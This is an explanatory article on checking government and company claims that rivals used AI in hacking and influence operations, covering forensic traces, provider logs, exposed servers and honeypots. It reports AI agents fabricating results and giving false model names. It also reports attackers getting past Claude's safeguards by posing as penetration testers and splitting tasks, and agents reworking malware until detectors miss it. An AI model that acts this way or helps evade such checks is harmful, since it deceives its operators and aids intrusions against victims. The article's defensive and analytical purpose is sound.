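# Verifying government claims that adversaries used AI in cyber or influence operations

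## What does a government assert when it says a rival used AI?

Governments have long accused one another of hacking and of influence operations, which are covert or deceptive efforts to shape what an audience believes or does. Each accusation involves attribution, a judgment of who carried out the operation and whether a state directed it. Many newer accusations also claim that the rival used artificial intelligence (AI) to find a way into computers, to run an intrusion with few human operators, or to produce fake articles and videos. Much of the evidence is secret, so anyone deciding how far to believe an accusation has to start with exactly what it asserts.

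Many states, including Russia and China, now publicly blame others for cyber operations, according to EU Cyber Direct. The United States accuses Russia and China, and China has accused American agents of attacking the 2025 Asian Winter Games in Harbin.

### Five claims in one accusation

On December 31, 2024 the U.S. Treasury announced sanctions against the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow organization founded by the Russian ideologue Aleksandr Dugin. The accusation takes up a couple of paragraphs but makes five separate claims, and most accusations of this kind break up the same way:

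1. The operation happened. Someone made and spread deepfakes (fabricated video, images or audio) and false stories about candidates in the 2024 US election.
2. A named actor did it. The Treasury blamed the center and its director, Valery Korovin, whom, as The Record reported, it also sanctioned.
3. A state directed that actor. According to the Treasury, an officer of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, gave Korovin his directions, and the GRU supplied money.
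4. The actor used AI. The center's staff worked with generative AI tools.
5. AI changed what the operation could achieve. In the Treasury text as reprinted in The Iran Primer's *U.S. Sanctions Iranian Organization for Election Interference*, the tools served to create disinformation "quickly".

Speed is a modest gain. Writing false stories faster does not mean that more people read them, let alone believed them.

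In a hypothetical case, the tax office of a country called Norland goes offline, and a minister says that neighboring Sudland attacked it with AI. Any of the five claims in that statement could be false. A botched software update may have caused the outage. Someone may have broken in, but not the group the minister named, which had only rented the same server a month earlier. The named group may have done it to sell the tax records, without orders from anyone. Sudland's spy agency may have ordered the attack, but the group used ordinary scripts that a competent programmer could have written years ago. Or the group may have used a chatbot to polish the grammar of its emails, then got in with a password from an old leak. In that last version, four of the five claims are true, but the minister's statement is still misleading because the break-in didn't depend on AI.

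In 2016, Australia's first online census crashed within hours, and officials and the public speculated that a sophisticated foreign state was responsible. Months of investigation found a poorly built system and an amateur attack, according to *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts With Knowing They're Happening* (Egan and Nie, 2026).

The five parts do not always build on one another, because an accuser can be sure that AI was used without knowing who used it. On December 5, 2026, the FBI warned that hackers had been running AI-enabled campaigns around the world since at least October, but it did not identify the people or groups responsible (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). More often, the use of AI is the uncertain part. Egan and Nie wrote in February 2026 that the US government had no systematic way to tell whether an attack came from new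 AI capabilities or conventional methods.

### How investigators trace an operation to a state

The second and third claims still rest on methods that investigators used to trace hackers long before AI was involved. Lin's *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* explains that an attack can be attributed to a machine, to the person at the keyboard, or to the party ultimately responsible. In his invented scenario, a man named George, working from Greece, takes over an 84-year-old woman's computer in Arkansas and uses it to attack a Pentagon computer in San Francisco. George is a Chinese citizen and a member of a Russian crime group, whose boss recently had dinner with a friend in Russia's security service, the FSB. One could make a case against Greece, China, the gang or Russia. Forensic work on the machines may trace the attack to the keyboard in Greece, but it cannot establish whom George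 was working for.

Investigators usually begin with indicators of compromise, which are technical traces of an intrusion that others can search for, such as internet addresses, file fingerprints and domain names. Next they examine the tools and methods used, the first step in the order that the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2025) lays out for members of Congress. Hackers reuse code, so rare code is a good clue to who is responsible, though code that everyone uses is nearly worthless. *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) gives the example of Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, and Duqu, a related program built for remote access. The two shared key modules that were not in wide circulation, so researchers were reasonably certain that the same people wrote both. In TrendAI's *Threat Attribution Framework*, a security firm grades each piece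 of evidence with a letter for the reliability of the source and a number for how credibly it ties to the actor. A custom-built malware loader gets an A2, while a single internet address gets only a D4. Outsiders can check this step fairly well if someone gives them a sample of the code.

The skill behind an attack also used to suggest that a state was responsible. Stuxnet's makers needed centrifuges to test it on, which few governments and probably no private group could have managed. AI weakens that inference. In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that AI had removed the skill advantage that once set state hackers apart. *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (Otto, 2026) lists "an exploit foundry run by Chinese undergraduates" among the disrupted operations. Google made a similar point that month about attackers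 with few resources, according to *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026).

The next kind of evidence is infrastructure, such as the servers intruders use to send commands. Intruders often reuse servers to save money, which links one break-in to another. Renting a server also leaves registration records and logs with the hosting company, which police can demand but outsiders mostly can't. Security firms, however, scan the internet for such servers and sometimes find useful evidence on them. In June 2026 the firm Hunt.io found 13 servers in Hong Kong that held victims' source code, attack scripts and the operators' own logs. The attackers had used two AI products, Claude Code and a DeepSeek model, to rework attack code and generate fake login pages, according to SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks*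 (2026). Public evidence for the fourth claim is rarely more direct than an operator's logs, but who, if anyone, gave the operators their orders is a separate question.

Targets and timing further narrow the list of suspects. One spying program searched for the terms "NATO" and "EU Energy Dialogue", which a credit card thief would have no reason to look for. In a 2014 case against Chinese military hackers, American prosecutors noted that the hackers' command servers were active during Shanghai office hours and inactive over lunch, at night and on weekends. Rid and Buchanan warn that intruders can easily fake such patterns, as well as language settings, to create a false flag, evidence meant to make the operation look like someone else's work. Investigators therefore use these clues to support a theory they already have. Outsiders with the files can check the timestamps themselves, but they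 depend on victims coming forward to learn who was targeted.

Outsiders have done some of their best work by using operators' mistakes. In 2014 Nathaniel Hartley, a researcher at the security firm CrowdStrike, investigated a hacker with the handle "cpyy", using the kind of material that other people can look up. Registration data connected the handle to a man named Chen Ping. Blogs and an online photo album then led Hartley to pictures of military hats, equipment and buildings, which he used to identify the location as the Shanghai headquarters of a Chinese army unit.

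The last kind of evidence is human or intercepted intelligence, and outsiders see almost none of it. In 1998 American officials discovered that foreign spies were inside the networks of the Pentagon, NASA and several universities, an affair known as Moonlight Maze. A military task force started with the forensic data, then added intercepts, human sources and past overhead images of suspect buildings, which it checked for recently installed communications equipment. According to Rid and Buchanan, these extra sources made it possible to blame the Russian government with reasonable certainty. Uncertainty tends to grow as the questions move from the technical to the political, and governments use secret intelligence to reduce it. Outsiders are therefore often least able to check the claim with the largest political consequences, which is that a state directed the operation.

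A private firm can come close to identifying the party responsible without secret sources. In 2013 the security firm Mandiant tied a hacking group to Unit 61398 of the Chinese army using internet addresses, keyboard settings, the choice of victims and the unit's recruiting. Mandiant expressed high confidence but conceded, in a passage that Lin quotes, that another secret organization of Chinese speakers might have been doing the same work "right outside of Unit 61398's gates". Investigators look for such rival explanations as the final step of the method, then normally assign a confidence level of low, moderate or high.

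### The forms an accusation takes

In explaining why states accuse each other openly, the Council on Foreign Relations distinguishes finding out what happened from deciding what to tell the public. The form a government chooses for a public accusation determines how much it has at stake if the accusation is wrong.

An indictment commits a government more than any other kind of accusation. Prosecutors charge named individuals with specific crimes and have to persuade a grand jury that there is probable cause. If a defendant ever appears, the prosecutors must prove the case in open court. The 2014 indictment of five Chinese officers came with exhibits, including records of the hackers' domain names and hours of activity. A sanctions notice, such as one from the Treasury, also has legal force and names people, but officials can issue one without first proving anything to a judge, and the evidence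 behind it can stay classified.

Agencies write technical advisories for network defenders, often jointly with other agencies or foreign partners. The FBI issued its December 5 warning alone, but the content is typical. Constantin (2026), in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*, reports that it lists 102 internet addresses and names no victims. A government that makes an accusation in a ministerial statement risks little beyond its reputation. Britain made an accusation at this level in December 2023, when it held the FSB responsible for a series of attempts to interfere in British politics.

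An anonymous briefing is the weakest form of assertion, because an official can disown it the next day. In December 2026, American officials anonymously told The New York Times that hackers tied to China had most likely breached CIA and FBI systems with ARTEX, an open-source program that lets a language model run many stages of an intrusion (Constantin, 2026, *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems*). The Reuters story, which The Jerusalem Post ran as *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*, noted that the agency could not independently verify the account.

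The Congressional Research Service ranks sources in a similar order, with a court's finding of guilt above even an indictment. It places research by security firms below any official statement by the US government, and reports from unnamed officials lower still. This order reflects authority, so a reader who wants to check a claim may need a different one. Outsiders can test an advisory that lists addresses and file fingerprints, even if it accuses nobody, but a minister's speech may give them nothing to test.

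Most official accusations include little proof. *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations* (Paulus, 2023) compared 164 accusations made by the United States (109), Germany (32), Australia (17) and Japan (6). All gave details of the operation, but only some mentioned technical evidence or cited sources, and just a few stated a level of confidence.

### Who could check, and what depends on it

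States act on these judgments. ORF America treats high-confidence attribution to a state as a precondition for indictments, sanctions and other penalties, and a government that retaliates on a false second or third claim punishes the wrong party. The fourth and fifth claims matter more for AI regulation. Suppose legislators restrict open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because they believe one made a break-in possible. If the intruders actually used a stolen password, the restriction would not prevent similar break-ins.

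Some adversaries also target public trust directly. The Cipher Brief points out that a false flag can work by making the public doubt the official account, which weakens the political will to respond. It need not fool intelligence services, which have more than forensic traces to go on. Governments make such doubt easier to create when they publish little. Florian Egloff, whose work the University of Oxford summarizes, finds that public attributions by states and security companies often lack both transparency and verifiability.

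The legal scholar Eichensehr (2020) sees value in having many attributors, inside and outside government. Security firms, the most active outside government, hold malware samples and data from customers' networks, but they also sell protection against the threats they describe. Only AI developers have records of what users asked their models to do. Egan and Nie stress that Anthropic caught a Chinese campaign against about 30 companies and agencies in 2025 because it ran on Anthropic's own platform. Anthropic would not have seen the same campaign on another company's model. Google is both a security firm and an AI developer. *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports Google's findings on Chinese and North Korean hackers who used AI to analyze stolen information and impersonate recruiters.

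Academics can re-examine published code and data and have less commercial interest in the findings, but they seldom get access to a victim's network. Journalists can find witnesses and leaked documents, but they may also just repeat what an official told them. Courts are the only checkers that can compel people to produce evidence and let the accused answer it. However, a case has to reach them first, and hackers who work for a foreign state rarely appear in court.

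Other states are the only outsiders with their own intelligence services, so their agreement could be the best independent corroboration available, meaning support that does not rely on the accuser's evidence. But their agreement is often not independent. Paulus found that states sometimes back another country's accusation without making their own assessment, and a joint statement by ten governments may rely on evidence from only one of them.

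## What traces does AI leave in a cyberattack?

An attacker who uses AI may leave traces in the AI company's records, on the attacker's own machines and in the victim's network. Outsiders usually see only what the people who hold this evidence decide to publish. A few traces come close to proving that a language model was used, while others, such as the speed of the attack, could also come from the ordinary automated tools that hackers have used for decades.

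### Provider logs

The best evidence is in provider logs, the AI companies' records of how people used their models. If a hacker asks a model to fix attack code that failed, the log can contain the request, the answer, the time and the account. An investigator can then separate the steps the model carried out from the ones the hacker did by hand. Outsiders can't read these logs unless the company shares them or a court orders it to.

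An AI company's logs may still lead only to a reseller's account, not to the attacker. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says attackers get access to models partly through illegal resellers (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

An attacker who runs an open-weight model on a private machine leaves none of this evidence, because no company receives the requests. BeyondMachines points out that defenders also can't spot the model by watching for connections to OpenAI or its competitors. Attackers with enough resources can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model. Egan and Nie wrote in February 2026 that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind the best models.

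According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), ARTEX has no model of its own, so its users connect it to one, such as Claude, GPT, DeepSeek or Kimi. DeepSeek's Flash models were the most common on the ARTEX installations that attackers controlled. The FBI says this is because they are capable, fairly cheap, and show no visible safeguards when a user presents the job as penetration testing, an authorized break-in meant to find weaknesses. Renting a DeepSeek model over the internet leaves a log, but it may be held by a company in China that American investigators cannot compel to hand it over.

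### Servers that attackers left open

Investigators without a provider log may still find the attackers' own records, as Hunt.io did in June 2026. *Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek to Target Government* (2026) describes how the firm searched the internet for servers that returned the same web header as known control servers for a piece of malware. At least three of the 13 servers had folders that anyone could browse, and Hunt.io read the files on two of them.

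One folder held 2,431 files, and researchers found hundreds of output files from AI sessions, timestamped June 8 to 12. Claude Code, an Anthropic program that lets a model run commands on a computer, executed the commands and kept the sessions going, while a DeepSeek model did the reasoning and wrote the scripts. A government that saw only the name "Claude Code" might therefore blame Anthropic's model for what DeepSeek's model did, and Anthropic's logs might contain little about the attack.

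Sometimes a program found on the server played no part in the attack. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, examined another operator's exposed files and found Claude Code there too, but the operator had used it only to test connections. The operator carried out the attack mainly with Hermes Agent and a DeepSeek model. Hermes is an AI agent, a language model connected to tools so that it can carry out many steps by itself. Unit 42 could tell how each program had been used only because it had the session logs and configuration files.

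Logs can also show how closely a person supervised the work. Hunt.io's *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended* reports that an operator ran the Hermes agent in a mode that skips human approval for dangerous commands. An accuser who says AI ran an attack almost alone needs evidence of this kind.

These finds are becoming fairly common. The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026) describes a server on which Claude Code and another agent, OpenClaw, supported an operation with more than 900 confirmed break-ins. But investigators depend on attackers' mistakes, so the finds overrepresent careless operators. An attacker could also plant false logs, although faking hundreds of session files that match the stolen data would take far more work than changing a language setting. Anyone who didn't examine the server while it was open has to trust the firm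 that copied it. Hunt.io published addresses, file fingerprints and excerpts, so others can check the malware but not most of the AI activity. Hunt.io considered the evidence consistent with attackers based in China but declined to name a group.

### Prompts inside malware, and the PromptLock false alarm

Some malware contains prompts that it sends to an AI model, which writes the attack code while the malware runs. Anyone with a copy of the file can read the prompts, so outsiders can check this trace more easily than most others. Ukraine's accusation over a program called LAMEHUG relies partly on this kind of evidence. The file shows what someone built, but not whether anyone used it in an attack.

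In August 2025, researchers at the security firm ESET found ransomware, which they named PromptLock, on VirusTotal, a website that checks uploaded files for malware. Ransomware typically encrypts a victim's data so that the attacker can demand payment. PromptLock contained fixed prompts for gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. In response, the model wrote small scripts that listed the files on a computer, inspected them, copied some out and encrypted them. ESET (2025) announced "the first AI-powered ransomware" in a press release on August 27.

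The text of ESET's press release was more careful than its headline. It called PromptLock a proof of concept, and ESET's researchers had not seen the program in any real attack. BeyondMachines reported that the Bitcoin address in the code was one associated with Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor, so it was unlikely to be meant for collecting ransoms.

The files came from researchers at New York University's Tandon School of Engineering, who had built a prototype to study whether a language model could run an entire ransomware attack, from mapping the system to writing the ransom note. According to iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*, they uploaded it to VirusTotal during routine testing without clearly marking it as academic work, and it did not function outside the laboratory. According to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked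 Concern Was NYU's Work*, ESET learned where the files came from two days after its announcement, while ESET dated its update September 3. In that update, ESET stood by its description of PromptLock as the first known case of AI-powered ransomware.

ESET was right about how the program worked. The prompts were real, and the model did write the code. But no criminal was involved and no one was attacked, which ESET could not have learned from the file alone.

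### Names and speed in the victim's network

Victims hold records of the traffic that reached their systems. The FBI's December 5 warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), describes what an AI agent's traffic looks like, using "super intelligence" for what most people would call AI. The easiest signs to look for are names. ARTEX attackers may leave "artex" in file names or in the user agent, the text a program uses to identify itself to a website. The FBI gives the example "artex-auth-pentest".

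However, the FBI warns that attackers may change or fake the user agent after their initial reconnaissance. Some traffic also carries reassuring words such as "authorized". Anyone who wants an ordinary break-in to look like an ARTEX attack can simply type in the ARTEX name. Even a genuine match reveals little about who was responsible, because ARTEX was free to download until its developer withdrew it in October 2026, and copies still circulate. By early November, researchers had counted more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet.

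The FBI also lists three kinds of behavior that are common in AI agents:

- They make decisions faster than people do.
- They rapidly modify requests that failed.
- They use credentials, such as passwords, that they have just discovered.

An attacker can't disguise an AI agent's speed as easily as a name, because slowing the agent down gives up much of its advantage. But conventional programs are fast too. The NotPetya worm of 2017 automatically reused passwords from the machines it infected, without using a language model.

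Corrections are stronger evidence of AI use when nobody could have scripted them in advance. Suppose a government portal rejects a request because the date is in the wrong format and a department code is missing. Two seconds later, a new request fixes both problems. A conventional tool would usually work through a list of prepared variations, and a person would need longer just to read the error message. An accuser could publish that exchange with its timestamps, without naming the victim, and outsiders could judge it for themselves.

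### Decoys for AI agents

Researchers have tried to turn such behavior into a test. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) describes decoy servers, or honeypots, run at Palisade Research, an AI safety organization. The researchers hid instructions in the servers' welcome message, in the output of common commands and in some of the files. One instruction was to enter a made-up command, "cat8193", followed by the name of the first US president. A language model may well follow this instruction, which an ordinary bot can't do.

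A curious human could obey the instruction too, so Reworr and Volkov also measured response times. Their own test agents typically answered within 1.7 seconds, while people needed several seconds to read and type. Timing alone could not have identified AI agents, because most of the ordinary bots that attacked the servers also answered in under 1.7 seconds.

In about three months the decoys recorded 8,130,731 attempts and 8 potential AI agents, about one per million attempts. The true number could be lower, because Reworr and Volkov suspected that a person was behind one session that followed the hidden instructions, in which the gaps between commands often exceeded ten seconds. It could also be higher, because an agent that ignored the instructions would have been mistaken for a bot. The count dates from January 2025, long before ARTEX, so it is a poor guide to how common such attacks are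 now.

Hidden instructions have since become less useful. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, found them unreliable against leading models such as Claude Opus 5, and an agent that detects one can leave. They therefore built decoys that ask for identifying information as a normal part of the task. One decoy offers access keys for a group of substations, but the agent must first name the model it runs on and write several short work records. The researchers then compare the wording of those records with samples from known models.

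Across 15 models, this combination identified the right one in 90% to 92% of runs on two decoys, mostly because agents gave their real names. Writing style alone was 36% to 54% accurate, depending on the decoy and the test. When the researchers told six models to give a false name, the agents did so in 92% of runs, and the accuracy of the combined method, which accepts any plausible name, fell to 8%. Writing style still identified the model in 77% of those runs, though only on a single kind of task.

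Agents also gave wrong names when nobody had told them to. Thirteen of the 15 models identified themselves at some point as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a retired Anthropic model, although only one came from Anthropic. An investigator who found that name in a victim's records and believed it would probably blame the wrong company.

Pasquini and colleagues had similar success identifying the harness, the software that runs a model's commands. In 92% of runs, they correctly identified which of four harnesses the attacker was using, based on quirks such as how long it waits before stopping a slow command. But they staged all of these attacks themselves, and the method only helps a victim who set up decoys beforehand. It also can't identify who is behind an attack, because state hackers and unaffiliated individuals can run the same model in the same harness.

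### The style of the code

Investigators sometimes infer that AI was used from the way malware is written. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security specialists, cites an analysis of a backdoor used by affiliates of the RansomHub gang. The code had well-structured classes, meaningful variable names and robust error handling, which ISACA calls hallmarks of AI output. Anyone with a sample of the malware can examine its style, but style is the weakest of the traces because careful programmers write the same way and an attacker can tell a model to write messy code.

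### The withdrawn ransomware paper

Claims about AI can also spread widely without any of these traces. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, an April 2025 MIT Sloan School of Management working paper by Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, stated that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks in 2023 and 2024.

They got this figure by attributing 2,272 of 2,811 recorded attacks (80.83%) to groups that they described as using AI. If a member of the LockBit gang had once used a chatbot to translate a ransom note, all 815 LockBit attacks could have counted toward the total. The percentage measures the share of recorded ransomware attacks that came from those groups and doesn't show whether anyone used AI in a particular attack.

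The evidence about the groups was thin as well. LockBit, RansomHub, ALPHV and BlackBasta account for three quarters of the 2,272 attacks. Siegel and colleagues cite advisories from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, for all four, but the security researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that the CISA reports they cited never mentioned AI, according to *MIT releases, then quietly removes, nonsense AI cybersecurity paper*. For the Akira gang, Siegel and colleagues cite a web page that predicts AI-driven attacks in 2025, after the years in question. They also call two 2017 worms, NotPetya and WannaCry, AI-powered, though both followed fixed code.

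Two of the paper's four authors worked for Safe Security, a company that sells an AI security product. Beaumont also pointed out that Siegel sat on the company's advisory board, which the paper did not disclose. By September 2025, the trade press was making the claim more strongly. Sivesind (2025), in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, wrote that AI had "powered" the attacks and that the statistic "isn't theoretical". TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* reports that Beaumont and Marcus Hutchins, another well-known researcher, then ridiculed the paper, and that MIT Sloan withdrew it. The school also gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral title, according to Techzine.

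Beaumont's position was that "Generative AI ransomware is not a thing". His evidence, quoted by Pixel Envy, was that companies responding to real incidents kept finding the same ways in, such as stolen passwords and unpatched devices. That is a good reason to doubt that AI was responsible for the break-ins, but the gangs could still have used AI for something else, such as writing their emails.

### When attackers used AI but may not have needed it

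Proof that attackers used AI does not show that it made a difference. In the case Hunt.io found in June, the attackers got into a Thai government system with SQLMap, a free tool that automated this kind of database attack long before ChatGPT. Even if Claude Code entered the commands, a person could have run the same tool. Hunt.io also reports that the models reworked attack code after failed attempts. That is better evidence that AI helped, although a skilled programmer might have made the same fixes more slowly.

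The NCSC reached a similar view of AI-assisted attacks in general. In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), published on November 24, the agency reported "a marked rise" in such attacks since September. It said AI had made attackers faster, cheaper and more persistent. But "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", the agency wrote in a passage that Martin quotes, and it said the tools offered no capability that a typical attacker couldn't already get. Good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The attacks were also noisy and therefore easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that future tools might be stealthier.

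AI can make an attack more damaging even when the attack isn't novel. The NCSC itself noted that attackers can now find in minutes a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. If Sudland's hackers used an agent to find such a key in Norland's tax office, the weakness was old, but without AI the office might still be online. The FBI emphasizes this effect more, reporting that some ARTEX intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours, and that people with minimal expertise can now attack several complex targets at once.

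The NCSC's judgment may also soon be out of date, because it describes the tools attackers were using in the fall of 2026. On December 1, a week after that judgment, the agency warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in the leading models changes the risk for all organizations.

To show that AI mattered in a particular case, an accuser needs a comparison, such as the same group's failed attempts on the same target before it had an AI agent, or the number of systems one operator attacked per day with and without one. A victim's traffic records will rarely be enough, because they cover only one target and don't show how many people were running the attack. Provider logs or an exposed server might supply the missing evidence.

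## What do AI developers' threat reports prove?

AI developers seldom share their logs outside the company. The public usually gets a threat report instead, describing misuse or attacks that the company detected. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all publish them. These reports are usually convincing about what someone asked a model to do, less convincing about who that person was, and least convincing about whether a government gave the orders.

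### What a developer can and can't see

Besides the prompts and answers in its logs, a developer has any files the user uploaded and account data such as phone numbers, internet addresses and payment details. Users can fake much of the account data. Anthropic blocks access from Iran, but its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes Iranian propagandists who registered with foreign phone numbers and hid their location with VPNs. They revealed who they were by telling Claude where they worked.

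AI developers may also catch an operation earlier than anyone else. A social media company usually notices a network of fake accounts once it has started posting, while Anthropic may see the operators choosing targets and inventing biographies for fake reporters. But once a user copies the text out of the chat window, Anthropic has to rely on public posts and other companies' data to trace it. In a cyberattack, Anthropic can see the commands Claude wrote and the results that came back to Claude, but not the rest of the victim's network or anything the hackers did by hand or with another company's model.

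Logs can also implicate the wrong person. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties and media outlets using API keys, the codes that let software use a paid AI account, stolen from Anthropic's customers. The hacktivist blended the attack traffic with the customers' own, so anyone who looked only at the account would have suspected the customer. Other attackers avoid the AI companies' services. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI in Breached Clouds* (Ticong, 2026) reports that China-linked hackers ran AI inside their victims' cloud systems, which made outside monitoring harder.

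An AI developer's logs will rarely show who ordered an operation, because a superior can give orders in person. Sometimes a user mentions a superior or uploads an official document, but that evidence is reliable only if the user is honest.

### GTG-1002, the campaign Anthropic blamed on China

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that someone was using Claude to attack organizations in several countries. It spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) calls the attackers GTG-1002 and describes them as a Chinese state-sponsored group. They had targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had broken into a handful.

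The attackers built their system around Claude Code and connected it to ordinary hacking tools, most of them open source. They told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defenses. Their software split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. A person entered a target, and Claude mapped the target's systems, looked for weaknesses, wrote attack code and reported back. People approved the break-in, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of data to take.

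Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. It based this on the pace, number and pattern of requests, which peaked at several per second. The logs already showed that Claude was doing the work. The speed is good evidence that the work was also highly automated, because nobody could type each instruction that fast.

The percentage is harder to interpret, because Anthropic doesn't explain what it counted. In one of its examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes, so the AI accounted for between 86% and 99% of the working time. Its share of the most important decisions was much lower, because people chose the targets and authorized the attacks. A minister could therefore cite the report to support a claim that AI carried out the campaign almost alone, or that humans controlled it throughout.

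Claude's output also misled its operators. It contained false claims of having obtained working passwords, and it presented publicly available information as important discoveries. Investigators who believed everything Claude wrote in the logs would also count too many break-ins. Anthropic says it validated the handful of successful break-ins but doesn't explain how.

### What the critics got right

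Security researchers, including Murray (2025) in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, complained mainly that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, so other organizations couldn't tell whether they were victims too. A researcher called djnn, quoted in The Stack, pointed out that Anthropic hadn't named the hacking tools or said what kind of information the attackers took. Anthropic did notify affected organizations and share information with authorities and industry partners, so some defenders may have received more than the public did, but this doesn't let anyone else check Anthropic's account.

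The Stack contrasts this with a report from the previous month by the security firm Volexity, on a group Volexity believed was linked to China. Volexity has no AI model of its own, so it had no provider logs. It still published indicators and explained that it inferred the use of AI from the hackers' nonsensical decisions, their pace and the variety of their campaigns. Anthropic had far better evidence of AI use but gave outsiders less information they could use.

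The attribution was the weakest part of Anthropic's account. The company expressed "high confidence" that the Chinese state had sponsored the group, in a statement quoted by The Stack, but its full report gives no reasons. In 2013, by contrast, Mandiant set out its case against Unit 61398, so others could look for flaws in it. Anthropic did describe the hackers as well-resourced and professionally coordinated, but it later said that skill is no longer a good sign of state backing. The open-source tools didn't help identify a sponsor either. Anthropic may well have had better evidence, such as account records, but readers could not check it. Its September 2026 report calls the 2025 operation only "a suspected state-sponsored campaign", which could reflect new doubts or just looser wording.

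Another researcher, known as The Grugq, asked why Chinese hackers would need Anthropic if China was doing so well in AI. But Chinese operators do use American models. In June 2026, OpenAI reported on two propaganda campaigns, both probably from China, that had used ChatGPT.

Later cases have weakened the doubts about autonomy. Murray was skeptical that the attackers could have made Claude Code work so reliably, and suggested that its hallucinations might explain their low success rate. That was reasonable in November 2025, but Hunt.io has since found an agent attacking Thailand's finance ministry with the approval step switched off, and the FBI has warned of largely automated intrusions. These cases show that attackers can do what Anthropic described, which makes its account of the AI more believable, but they aren't evidence of whether China was behind the 2025 campaign.

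Some critics also questioned Anthropic's motives. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of using "dubious studies" to scare people into regulating open-source models out of existence. LeCun had a stake in this too, since Meta had released open-weight models. The case is a poor argument for restricting open models, because the hackers used a closed one and used deception to get past its safeguards. But Anthropic could detect and ban them only because it controls the service Claude runs on, which is an argument for closed models.

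Anthropic had a commercial motive too. Its report recommended AI for cyber defense and said its investigators had relied on Claude. The Stack recalls that in 2024 Anthropic's security chief promoted a model's ability to find software flaws using an example in which the model had apparently invented both the flaw and the fix. Yet the company was admitting that attackers had used its product to break into government agencies, which is bad publicity and invites regulation. These motives are a good reason to discount words like "unprecedented", but they don't make it likely that Anthropic invented the attack.

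### GTG-20006 and a better-documented accusation

In September 2026, Anthropic gave outsiders much more to check. Its main Russian hacking case concerns a threat actor it calls GTG-20006, whose targets included Ukrainian officials, European government bodies and makers of military drones. Anthropic published indicators of compromise and named the malware, so defenders could search their own systems for traces of the group.

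Anthropic also said its attribution was consistent with public reporting that links the hackers to Midnight Blizzard. That is Microsoft's name for a group that the American and British governments have tied to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. One operator spoke Russian and used the handle "JackPoterz".

The hackers had also broken into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels. They redirected guests to servers that offered malware, then used stolen guest records to identify people connected to Ukraine. Microsoft had described this method in July 2026 under the name CaptiveCrunch.

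Microsoft and Anthropic observe different activity, so their agreement is stronger evidence than a second report from either would be. But their reports are not fully independent, because Microsoft published first and Anthropic shares intelligence with other companies. The phrase "consistent with public reporting" could mean that Anthropic identified the group itself or that it recognized the group from what others had published. Together, the reports are good evidence that the hotel attacks happened, but the link to the Russian state still depends heavily on the earlier work on Midnight Blizzard.

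According to Anthropic, the group's AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware, and rebuilt the malware until the products no longer detected it. Security firms could test part of this claim using their own samples. If it is true, they should find a series of slightly different versions, each appearing soon after a product flagged the last one. A human team could produce the same series more slowly, so the firms would also need to check how quickly each version followed the last.

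In another case, Anthropic published many details about the operators but made a more limited claim. It traced an espionage operation to Chinese speakers who probably lived in Changsha. Two were undergraduates, one of whom had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for a job at another. The group scouted foreign governments, and some of the material it collected matched Chinese intelligence priorities. But all of its hands-on break-ins were against victims in China, which would be odd for a foreign espionage unit. Anthropic did not call the group state-sponsored. By that standard, Anthropic's 2025 claim about GTG-1002 needed more support than it got.

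### When generated text turns up in public

The September report contains evidence that outsiders can partly check. Anthropic banned four accounts whose users were writing for Russian state media, and found a Sputnik Africa post on X that exactly matched text generated by Claude. Two people are very unlikely to write the same long passage by chance, so if Claude produced the text first, the user almost certainly passed it to Sputnik, directly or through someone else.

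Anthropic published a link to an archived copy of the post. Anyone can open it, confirm that it came from Sputnik Africa's account and search for earlier copies elsewhere. But only Anthropic can see the log entry and its timestamp, so unless outsiders get access to the logs, they have to trust Anthropic's account of both. The timestamp matters because a user could have pasted the post into Claude after it was published, for example to translate it.

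Exact matches were also rare. One of the four users, a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, spread fabricated claims about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, before the September 2025 parliamentary election. Anthropic found one Telegram post, with about 2,000 views, that matched this user's text exactly, and similar headlines at the news agency RIA Novosti. It couldn't tell how much of the outlets' total output came from Claude.

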